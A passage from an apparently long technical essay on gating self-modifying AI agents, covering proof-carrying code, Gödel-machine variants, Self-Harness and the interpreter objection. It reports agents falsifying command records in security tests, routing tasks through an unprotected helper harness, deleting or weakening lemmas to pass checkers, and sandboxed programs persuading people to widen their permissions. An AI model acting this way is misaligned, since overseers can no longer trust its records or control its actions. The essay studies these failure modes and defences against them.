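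A fixed gate can still be very permissive. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite its harness in the middle of a task. The agent starts with about 1,000 lines of code that it can edit, on top of about 20,000 that it can't. The protected code preserves the agent's history and includes a gate called the guardian, which controls whether a new version takes over. By default, the guardian checks only that the new version builds. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, agents that could edit their harness passed 96.9% of new tasks. Agents that couldn't passed the same share, but their model costs were higher; editing the harness cut those costs by 61%. This comparison measures the benefit of self-modification but not what would be lost with a stricter gate, which the researchers leave to future work.

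People also need a reliable record of the changes an agent makes to itself. Gertler and colleagues argue that the record must be kept where the agent can't write. But they say this isn't enough, because an agent that can turn off an approval might also keep the change from being recorded. They cite an investigation of OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, which found that agents had shared ways to make the record show commands other than the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording each change at the point where it takes effect and regularly comparing the record with an independent reading of the agent's actual settings.

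## Proof-carrying code and agents that must prove a change first

L3M and ETAS make an agent's code easy to check by limiting what the agent can write. A developer could instead let the agent write anything, as long as each change comes with a proof that it is safe. The gate then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

This idea comes from work on operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used it to run programs from untrusted sources inside the kernel, and a year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out more of the theory. The scheme has four steps:

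1. The host, such as an operating system, publishes a safety policy. The policy defines what a program may do, what the host guarantees when it starts the program, and which rules of reasoning a proof may use.
2. A condition generator, which is part of the policy, turns the program's code into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer of the program proves the statement and sends the host the code and the proof together.
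4. The host runs the generator on the code it has received, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting statement. If it does, the host runs the code without any further checks.

The host generates the statement to be proved, so the producer can't substitute an easier one. If someone alters the code in transit, the statement normally changes and the proof is no longer valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature only shows who supplied a program, which would be little help if the developer trusts an agent whose model has been manipulated by a prompt injection.

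### Reading an array within bounds

Suppose a host gives a program an array of *n* numbers, stored in locations *a* to *a* + *n* − 1. Under the host's policy, *n* is at least 1, and the program may read location *a* + *i* for any whole number *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, but no other location. This machine has no negative numbers. The program reads the first number in the array and uses it as the position of the next number to read:

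```
1  i = the number in location a
2  if i >= n, go to line 4
3  x = the number in location a + i
4  stop
```

The generator works backwards from the last line. For each line, it writes down what must be true for the program to run safely from there on.

| Line | Condition just before the line runs |
|---|---|
| 4 | None |
| 3 | The program may read location *a* + *i* |
| 2 | If *i* is less than *n*, the program may read location *a* + *i* |
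| 1 | The program may read location *a* and, if the number *v* stored there is less than *n*, it may also read location *a* + *v* |

The producer must prove that the condition for line 1 is true for every array the policy allows. The first half follows because location *a* is *a* + 0, and 0 is less than *n*. For the second half, the producer assumes that *v* is less than *n*. Since *v* can't be negative, it is between 0 and *n* − 1, so the policy allows the program to read location *a* + *v*.

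Without the test in line 2, the producer would have to prove that the program may read location *a* + *v* for every value of *v*. This is false for an array of ten numbers whose first number is 1,000,000, so no valid proof exists.

The eBPF verifier has to find an argument like this by itself, and rejects the program if it can't. A proof checker only has to follow the producer's argument, which can use any fact that the policy's rules can establish. For example, a program could replace *i* with the remainder after dividing it by *n*. It would then need no test, because the remainder is always less than *n*. The producer can use any instructions and optimisations, but has to prove that they are safe.

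### Proofs for packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. They wrote four filters by hand in DEC Alpha assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet, and read and write a small scratch area. It also required every jump to go forward, which ensured the filters would stop.

| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and supporting data | Time to check the proof |
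|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The checker was about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the generator and the policy.

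The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the Berkeley Packet Filter, eBPF's interpreted predecessor. They were also about 25% faster than filters confined by software fault isolation, even though a looser rule let the confined filters read the whole 2,048-byte block of memory containing the packet. Checking the TCP filter's proof took longer than starting the filter under either of these systems. The filter made up the lost time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation, or about one second and 28 seconds of traffic on the researchers' network.

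The filters were fast partly because the policy included facts that other systems couldn't use. For example, every packet on this kind of network is at least 64 bytes long, so a filter could read near the start of a packet without first checking its length. The researchers also wrote filters in Modula-3, a safe language, but had no way to give its compiler this fact, and the compiler left many of the checks in.

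A policy can also include rules that depend on data. In another example, the kernel gives a program access to one table entry, which the program may change only if the tag beside it is not zero. Software fault isolation can confine the program to a region of memory, but it can't enforce this rule.

Finding the proofs was the hard part. The researchers' theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and a person first had to add some facts about arithmetic. They also wrote a looping routine that ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, but they had to supply the loop's invariant by hand. Necula doubted that proving programs this way would scale to realistic sizes. He expected more from compilers that would produce a proof while translating a program, although such a compiler can carry over only properties the original program already has, such as using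 every value according to its type. A producer who can't find a proof can also add a run-time check, like line 2 of the array program, and prove the easier statement that results.

Myreen's proof for his self-modifying compiler had to cover in advance every instruction the compiler might write. An agent under Necula's scheme would instead prove a property of each new version of its harness when proposing it, so the developer wouldn't need a list of possible edits.

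### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The design resembles proof-carrying code in which one program is both producer and host.

The machine starts with a possibly poor problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add to a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, so they can't write an invalid step.

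The proof searcher looks for a proof that running a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher and even the requirement for a proof.

"Carrying on" includes continuing to search for better rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 50 to 60. The searcher would soon find another that would raise it to 80, but the first rewrite would rule that one out. Waiting then has an expected reward of about 80, so the machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite now. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, relative to its axioms and searcher, provided the axioms don't contradict each other.

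The machine doesn't always have to calculate these values. It may be able to prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the short time the change takes, whatever the exact benefit.

The search can be extremely slow, however. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the time, so finding a proof this way could take about 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as running the right program directly. Schmidhuber can still call the search's order of complexity optimal, because this factor stays the same as the problems get harder. He hopes the machine will find rewrites that speed up its searcher, but it has to find the first of them with the original, slow searcher.

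The machine also has to prove much more than a packet filter's author does. Necula and Lee's policy describes a processor and a few areas of memory. A proof about expected reward also needs axioms about the world where the machine earns it. For an agent that repairs software, these would have to cover the bugs that users will report and how a language model will respond to them. The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement and relies on benchmark results instead.

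### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Moser and colleagues explain why a gate that demands proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. In their impossibility theorem, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. A procedure can list every change the gate would accept by generating all possible proofs and checking each one. But no procedure can list every real improvement, because a change is an improvement only if the current agent never outputs 1 on that input, and no procedure can confirm this for every program where it is true. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted changes would give a complete list of improvements, which is impossible.

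For example, suppose the current agent searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the agent will never output 1, so replacing it with a program that just outputs 1 is an improvement. To get this change accepted, someone would have to prove the conjecture. Schmidhuber also describes a variant of his machine that makes a change once it has proved that the change does no harm. A gate with that rule would accept the replacement immediately, since no program can score more than 1.

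Schmidhuber argues that people can't do much either about improvements that nobody can prove. But people often adopt unproved improvements because they have tested them. When Xu's agent edited its harness to truncate long command outputs, its benchmark results improved, though nobody could have proved beforehand that they would. Requiring proofs therefore rules out useful changes mainly because the benefits of ordinary changes depend on things that nobody has described in axioms, and less because of mathematical oddities.

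### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when an agent has to approve a successor that will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent can trust its successors in this setting if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

Suppose that agent A acts only after proving, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster agent, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same system. A can't predict everything B will do, so it needs a general argument:

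1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything B does is safe.

A relies on the second step whenever it acts, but it can't prove that step in T. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. If A could prove the second step for every action, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, and its proofs couldn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

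The Gödel machine can run into this obstacle when it evaluates a new proof searcher, because the searcher's value depends on the rewrites it will make later.

One reply is to give B a slightly weaker proof system that T can prove reliable. B's own successor then needs a weaker system still, so each successor can prove less than the one before. Other researchers replace certainty with probabilities, so that an agent can strongly trust its own later reasoning without contradicting itself. This work is part of Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can reason about successors more capable than itself.

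Developers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker fixed. In Necula's scheme, the host's designers assume that the proof rules are reliable, and each proof is about one particular program, so nobody has to prove within the system that all its theorems are true. This prevents the agent from improving the checker or its rules, but a developer who wants a trustworthy gate would forbid that anyway.

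### AI-written proofs

Programmers have rarely proved their software correct because proofs take so much expert time. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) mentions a compiler, an operating-system kernel and cryptographic software as exceptions, all of which took a great deal of expert time to verify. AI models can now do much of this proof work.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, four collections of lemmas to prove. Lemmas are smaller theorems used to prove larger ones. The largest collection came from Iris, a system for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. An expert can take days to prove a single lemma in Iris. The researchers deleted the existing proofs, left the statements, and cut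 the agent off from the internet. Whenever the proof checker, Coq or Lean, rejected a proof, the agent received the error message and could try again, up to 30 times.

| Collection | Lemmas | Proved | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (Coq) | 4,257 | 100% | 79% |
| RustBelt, on the safety of Rust's libraries (Coq) | 217 | 100% | 73% |
| reglang, on regular languages (Coq) | 318 | 100% | 76% |
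| Parts of Iris not yet translated into Lean | 72 | 100% | 90% |

Earlier machine-learning systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks, and only about one in eight of the theorems in reglang. The agent spent about 380 hours on the Iris lemmas, an average of just over five minutes each. The slowest took 4.7 hours.

Coq users had already published proofs of most of these lemmas, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the agent's proofs of the Iris lemmas differed from the published ones. The 72 lemmas in the last row had no published proofs in Lean, although Iris contains corresponding material in Coq.

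Experts had also chosen lemmas that were true, useful and small enough to prove. Smaller lemmas were easier for the agent. The Coq version of the material in the last row has 49 larger lemmas, and the agent proved only 76% of them at the first attempt. An agent trying to prove something about a change to its own harness would have to work out the intermediate steps itself.

Yao tested more of the process, because the models had to write the program as well as the proof. They received 423 specifications, which state precisely what a program should do, and wrote their answers in Lean. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of them when allowed up to 50 model calls for each. Yao concludes that researchers now need harder benchmarks based on modern software.

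These results weaken the main practical objection to proof-carrying code. In 1996 people had to produce the proofs, but a self-modifying agent could write its own. The transfer argument's fourth premise, that developers can enforce a restriction without too great a burden, is therefore more plausible for proof requirements than it was a few years ago. Neither study tested the premise directly, because the agents worked on software unrelated to their own code.

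As with L3M's theorems, a proof means little if the agent can rewrite the statement it proves. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to edit the file could satisfy the checker by deleting a difficult lemma or weakening it, for example by replacing "this function sorts every list" with "this function sorts every empty list". Their harness therefore compares the statements with the originals and rejects edits that add axioms or mark a proof as unfinished.

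### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's scheme to an agent's actions instead of its code. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which carries out all of the agent's tool calls. Each call must come with a proof that it respects a contract agreed in advance.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Suppose it has already committed €900 and wants to book a hotel for €1,200. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, including that 900 + 1,200 is at most 2,000. This is false, so the agent can't prove it and the Airlock doesn't make the booking. The Airlock would also stop the agent from booking a badly rated hotel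 that pays the agency a commission, or from sending the passport to an address planted in an email, without having to detect the agency's motive or the prompt injection.

As with a sandbox, the guarantee holds however the agent rewrites itself, as long as it can't alter the Airlock or act without it.

An ordinary gateway could also enforce the travel contract, by adding up the payments and comparing addresses. Proofs are more useful when a rule is easy to state but its consequences are hard to work out. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not crash. It would be hard to write a rule in advance that identifies every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash. With their scheme, nobody has to write that rule, but the agent has to prove that each manoeuvre is safe.

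Such a proof depends on an accurate description of the world. For each tool, the contract includes a model of everything that might happen during a call, such as a price change or a cancelled booking. If a hotel charges a fee that the model leaves out, the agent can exceed the budget even though every proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that no formula can express some requirements, such as a hotel's suitability for a family. For these, the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The agent then proves that the expert gave the hotel a score of at least 7, which doesn't guarantee that the family will like it.

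### Can people write the specifications?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They consider this the only approach that can guarantee control over AI more capable than people. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it, so people could rely on a program they don't understand, written by an AI they don't trust, if they understand the specification and trust the checker. For neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI tools to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

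The results from Kan and colleagues and from Yao support the part of this argument about finding proofs. They provide no evidence about extracting code from neural networks, because both studies dealt with ordinary programs and mathematics.

Critics object that the properties people care about most cannot be written as specifications. A specification has to refer to things such as a program's inputs, outputs and memory contents, and nobody knows how to define "does not manipulate the user" or "harms no one" in those terms. A definition that looks right may permit something its writers never considered, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement can't repair a contract that specifies the wrong thing. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. Kan and colleagues name writing specifications as the next task for their agents, but someone would still have to judge whether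 a specification written by an AI expresses what people want.

Supporters of provable safety can reply that partial specifications are valuable too. Requiring that an agent never spends more than its budget or never writes outside one folder does not require a definition of harm. A proof also covers every case in its model, which matters because an attacker, or an agent under pressure to raise its score, may search for a case that testers overlooked. This reply is convincing for effects that pass through a computer interface, where the model can be fairly accurate. It is much weaker for later effects, such as whether a permitted message misleads its reader.

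The same difference applies to self-modification. An agent may be able to prove that its new version can't affect anything the old version couldn't, because this is a statement about permissions. Whether the new version gives better legal advice depends on clients, courts and the behaviour of a language model, for which nobody has adequate axioms. A developer could therefore demand proofs about an agent's authority, but would still need tests or human judgement to decide whether a change is an improvement.

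## Agents that edit all their code and are judged by tests

If tests have to decide whether a change is an improvement, a developer has a good case for letting the agent edit all of its code and relying on the tests alone.

First, hardly anyone can prove in advance that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests. The tool ought to help a coding agent, but it may confuse a model that learned to work with a different set-up, and the only way to find out is to try it.

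Second, restrictions exclude improvements that nobody foresaw. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that a model checking its answer with the whole conversation in view tends to repeat its earlier reasoning, so it changed the harness to clear the conversation and review the answer using only the task and the files. A list of permitted edits might not have included this change. Even with this freedom, however, the edits by all four of Xu's models fell into only a few kinds.

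Third, engineers usually make progress by experiment, and a failed experiment does little harm if the agent runs in a sandbox and the developer keeps the old version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark run. Its archive starts with one coding agent, which has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The machine then repeats five steps:

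1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own Python code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a larger set.
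5. The machine stores the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In a simplified version of the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, so the machine is twice as likely to pick the weaker agent.

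In 2025, 80 rounds of self-editing raised agents' score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software bugs, from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that was not used in those rounds. It solved 19% of a set of bugs with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the final code. One run took about two weeks.

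The search stalled sooner when the original agent did all the editing and when the machine kept only the latest version. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. Shah and Kathrotia note that searches which improve a single version step by step are easy to audit but often get stuck, because early design choices limit later ones.

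### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that is good at fixing bugs may be bad at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses each parent by the results of that agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants passed 8 of 40, while agent B passed 8 of 20 and its descendants passed 28 of 40. A scored higher itself, but counting descendants, A's family passed 20 of 60 tests (33%) and B's passed 36 of 60 (60%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It draws a random number for each agent from a range around the family's success rate and picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider when there are few results, so agents with few tests still have a chance of being picked. The machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor one early.

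Wang, Piękos and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions such as that proofs use no resources, a machine given the true potential of each family of agents could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The real machine estimates this potential from test results, and the guarantee does not extend to decisions based on that estimate.

Both machines started with the same agent and had 800 test runs each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

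Most such results come from a single run. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran the Huxley-Gödel selection rule 12 times for each combination of two models and two benchmarks, starting from a very simple agent. On tasks not used in the search, average gains ranged from 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. The standard deviation of final scores between runs was 2.4 to 4.7 points, so a single run can be misleading.

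### The best results of 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence for each edit. In earlier machines, the agent saw the record of one failure. In this one, it can also see two of its own runs on different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a system that uses no benchmark tasks during the search. The agent writes several changes separately, reads the resulting programs, and combines the compatible ones into a new version. Fixed checks confirm only that the new version runs, has the required parts and stays within the permitted files.

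| Tasks | Start | Darwin | Huxley | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 68.3% | – | 73.3% | 78.3% (Mendel) |
| Polyglot, subset | 50.8% | – | 77.9% | 93.2% (Mendel) |
| SWE-bench Pro, subset | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% (ELITE) |

The model in the first two rows was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its gain on Polyglot is remarkable for a model that small. ELITE came within three points of the others and finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's fixed checks, so even a system that relies on the model's judgement of its own code needed such checks.

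Improvements don't always carry over to other tasks. On a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the score of the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on Polyglot fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, while that of the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent rose to 26.7%.

Some gains may also come just from trying more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. With access to the tasks' own tests, the edited harnesses solved 69.7% of tasks on average. Attempting each task five times with the original harness, and using the tests to keep an attempt that passed, solved 82%. On 34 tasks kept out of the search, the original and edited harnesses both averaged 63.2%.

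### What the agents cannot edit

"All their code" means the agent's own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. Its designers left changes to the archive and the selection rule for future work. During the experiments, each agent ran in an isolated container with a time limit, and the designers monitored the agents' edits.

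These fixed parts are the system's trusted base, but they guarantee much less than a contract in ETAS does. The container limits the damage an agent can do, and the archive records which edits led to each version, but neither establishes that the code does what its developers want. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, repeated selection could amplify the omission, and that the code could become too complicated for people to understand. Moser and colleagues showed that measured scores can also rise while true scores fall.

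### Self-Harness: small edits and a strict gate

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit only declared parts of its harness, such as its instructions for starting a task, checking the result and recovering from errors. The system groups failed runs by cause. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.

The gate uses two sets of tasks. The model sees records of its runs on the "held-in" set but never sees the "held-out" set. The gate accepts an edit only if the number of passes rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It would reject an edit that gained ten passes on one set and lost one on the other. The system merges all compatible accepted edits, so the next version can contain a combination of edits that the gate has tested only individually.

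Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks. The table shows the success rate before and after the edits.

| Benchmark | Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
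| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% → 58.2% | 34.8% → 40.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% → 42.5% | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% → 62.8% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% → 60.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8% → 92.2% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The edits that produced these gains were short. For example, MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning, shown after 50 tool messages, that it might be stuck in a loop.

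All nine combinations improved on both sets, which is less surprising given that the gate rejected every edit that lowered either score. The held-out scores may also be too high, since the gate used those tasks to choose the edits. A third set, used only at the end, would have given a less biased measurement.

No experiment compares Self-Harness with free editing on the same model and tasks. The closest comparison is between two GLM models that both started with minimal harnesses. With Self-Harness, GLM-5 gained 14.2 points on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In Xu's experiment, the newer GLM-5.3 edited its harness freely and gained 12.7 points on unseen tasks from version 2.1. The similar gains don't suggest that Self-Harness's bounds reduced improvement, but each figure comes from fewer than 30 tasks, and Self-Harness, unlike Xu's experiment, used its held-out tasks to select edits.

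The results for the Qwen models are even harder to compare. Qwen3.5 gained 22 points on SWE-bench Verified with Self-Harness, and Qwen3.6 gained 10 with the Mendel Gödel Machine. Qwen3.5 started at 19.5% and Qwen3.6 at 68.3%, so Qwen3.5 had much more room to improve, and the harnesses and tasks also differed.

### Checking the answers instead of the agent

For some tasks, such as proving mathematical theorems in Lean, a developer can verify every answer without knowing anything about the agent that produced it. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem-proving agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools and working method, and the code that revises them. A fixed program checks each proof with Lean and does not rely on the agent's own report of success. Like Kan and colleagues' harness, the program rejects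 unfinished proofs and substituted theorems. It also reverses any tampering with the protected files.

An accepted proof is therefore correct however the agent has rewritten itself, provided that Lean and the fixed program work properly. But this doesn't show whether the agent's next attempt will succeed or whether its latest edit was good. One version solved only 13% of its training problems, while the original agent had solved 37% of the first set. That version had removed some code for breaking proofs into smaller steps because the code needed to start other programs, which the fixed program forbids.

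After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 unseen problems, compared with 12.7% for the original. The benchmark became harder as the agents improved. In a run with a fixed benchmark, the best agent reached only 32%. Li and colleagues ran each version of the experiment once. A hand-designed proof system that uses a different model solves 99.2% of the same problems.

L3M and ETAS check the agent's code, so their guarantees cover what the agent may do while it works. Lean checks only the result, so the developer still needs a sandbox to keep the agent from doing damage in the process. Few tasks have a checker as reliable as Lean. For example, a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

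### Will unrestricted agents win?

If one company restricts how its agents can modify themselves and a competitor's unrestricted agents improve faster, customers and investors may move to the competitor. The first company will then have to drop its restrictions or lose influence. This competition argument directly challenges the transfer argument's fourth premise, that restrictions will not put developers at such a disadvantage that they drop them. The competition argument holds only if freedom to modify themselves makes agents noticeably better and customers care about the difference. The experiments so far provide evidence only about whether that freedom makes agents better.

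Some of the evidence supports the argument. In HookEvo and BOXBOX, agents with broader permission to edit their harnesses did better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the same on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could edit only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also edit its tools and other parts of the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. But the agents were adapting to the game they were playing, so these scores don't show that they built better harnesses for other tasks.

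Xu's results suggest that free editing can replace much human work but has not yet surpassed it. Starting from 49 lines of code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 built harnesses that scored about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which engineers had built for these and similar models.

One reply is that unreliable self-edits also lower performance. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in Xu's experiment, ended 9.2 points below its starting score, while Codex raised the same model's score by 8.3. Luna had changed its harness to delete old messages when a conversation grew long. This removed information it needed, including users' requests, so its runs became longer. Luna attributed this to repeated useless attempts and cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

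Stronger models make such mistakes too. Sol's last edit made one category of tasks in the benchmark GAIA2 impossible to complete, and its score there fell from 47% to 38%. Testing edits first may help. In *VERSE* (2026), letting a model that improves harnesses also edit its own harness did not raise the score on Terminal-Bench. When the model could also try out each draft edit on a training task, the score rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, but with only one search per method.

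This reply is a good argument for testing edits but a weaker one for limiting what an agent may write. A developer can allow every kind of edit and still reject those that lower the score, which would probably have stopped Luna's decline. The reply may also weaken as models improve, since the stronger model in both model families Xu studied gained more from editing its harness.

The competition argument has a similar gap, because some restrictions would put a company at a greater disadvantage than others. Cutting long outputs short, reviewing an answer in a fresh conversation and replacing only part of a file would all fit within an ETAS contract, as would the connected changes in HookEvo. If most improvements are like these, a company that fixed its agents' authority but otherwise let them rewrite their code freely would be at little disadvantage. Requiring every edit to be in a total language,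 or to come with a proof that it raises performance, would probably be a much greater disadvantage.

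## Prompts and weights: rewriting without changing code

An agent's behaviour can change without a change to its code. The agent can write and run a separate program or save a new instruction for itself, or the system it belongs to can retrain its weights. A restricted language for editing the harness doesn't directly limit any of these.

### The interpreter objection

Some critics argue that forbidding an AI to edit its own code is pointless. Their argument has three premises:

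1. A generally capable AI must be able to carry out any computation.
2. A system that can carry out any computation can simulate any program, including an edited version of itself.
3. An AI that simulates an edited version of itself, and does whatever that version would do, behaves as if it had edited its code.

If all three are true, the ban forbids nothing.

Current agents can do this easily. Suppose a developer makes the file `harness.py` read-only, but the agent has a shell and can call its model. The agent can write a new harness called `helper.py`, pass every task to it and return its answers. The original file never changes, but it no longer determines how the agent works.

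People disputed the first premise before language-model agents existed. Some proposed an AI with fixed code that improves only by adding to a database of reasoning methods. A filter would admit sensible methods and reject ones such as "set the probability of P to 0", much as a proof checker rejects invalid steps. Critics replied that an AI can't learn as people do unless it writes code for its own use. The database would then fill with programs, and someone would have to show that each was safe in combination with all the others. Today's agents constantly write and run programs, which supports the critics, although L3M shows that a filter can still admit useful programs.

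The second premise is true in principle, but simulation takes time and requires a copy of what is being simulated. An agent that reaches its model only over a network has no copy of the weights to edit, so it can simulate an edited harness but not an edited model.

The third premise is false, because a program's behaviour includes its effects. For example, a web page can draw a complete imitation of a browser, with an address bar and a button for deleting files, and can calculate anything the real browser can. But the button deletes nothing, because the page still has only the access that the real browser gives it. If a page could delete files, the browser would have given it too much access, and a ban on simulating browsers wouldn't help. Simulation can extend what a program computes without giving it new authority, which is why capability-safe languages can let programs contain interpreters.

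The same is true of `helper.py`, which runs in the same sandbox as `harness.py` with the same permissions. Like any edited harness, it can skip checks that the original performed, but not checks in a gateway outside the sandbox.

Critics reasonably object that people act on what they see. A well-drawn imitation browser would fool many users, and web pages already persuade people to install programs that the pages couldn't install themselves. A program in a perfect sandbox could escape by convincing someone to edit the file that sets its permissions. An agent that can message a person can therefore indirectly do anything it can persuade that person to do.

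Defenders of the ban offered two answers. One was to train the staff to distinguish the AI's output from that of trusted software. This requires constant vigilance, and it helps less if the AI is very persuasive. The other was to have the staff ignore the AI's messages and use a trusted program that reads its beliefs directly from its memory, so the AI couldn't choose a convenient answer. This only works if the AI can't tamper with its stored beliefs and if it stores them in a readable form, which language models don't.

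The third premise still fails despite the rejoinder, because an agent whose code never changes can also persuade people. But when developers work out what an agent could affect, they do have to include the permissions of the people who read its messages. They can limit the agent's influence over these people, for example by having trusted software show the user the exact command that needs approval instead of the agent's description of it.

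### Saved instructions

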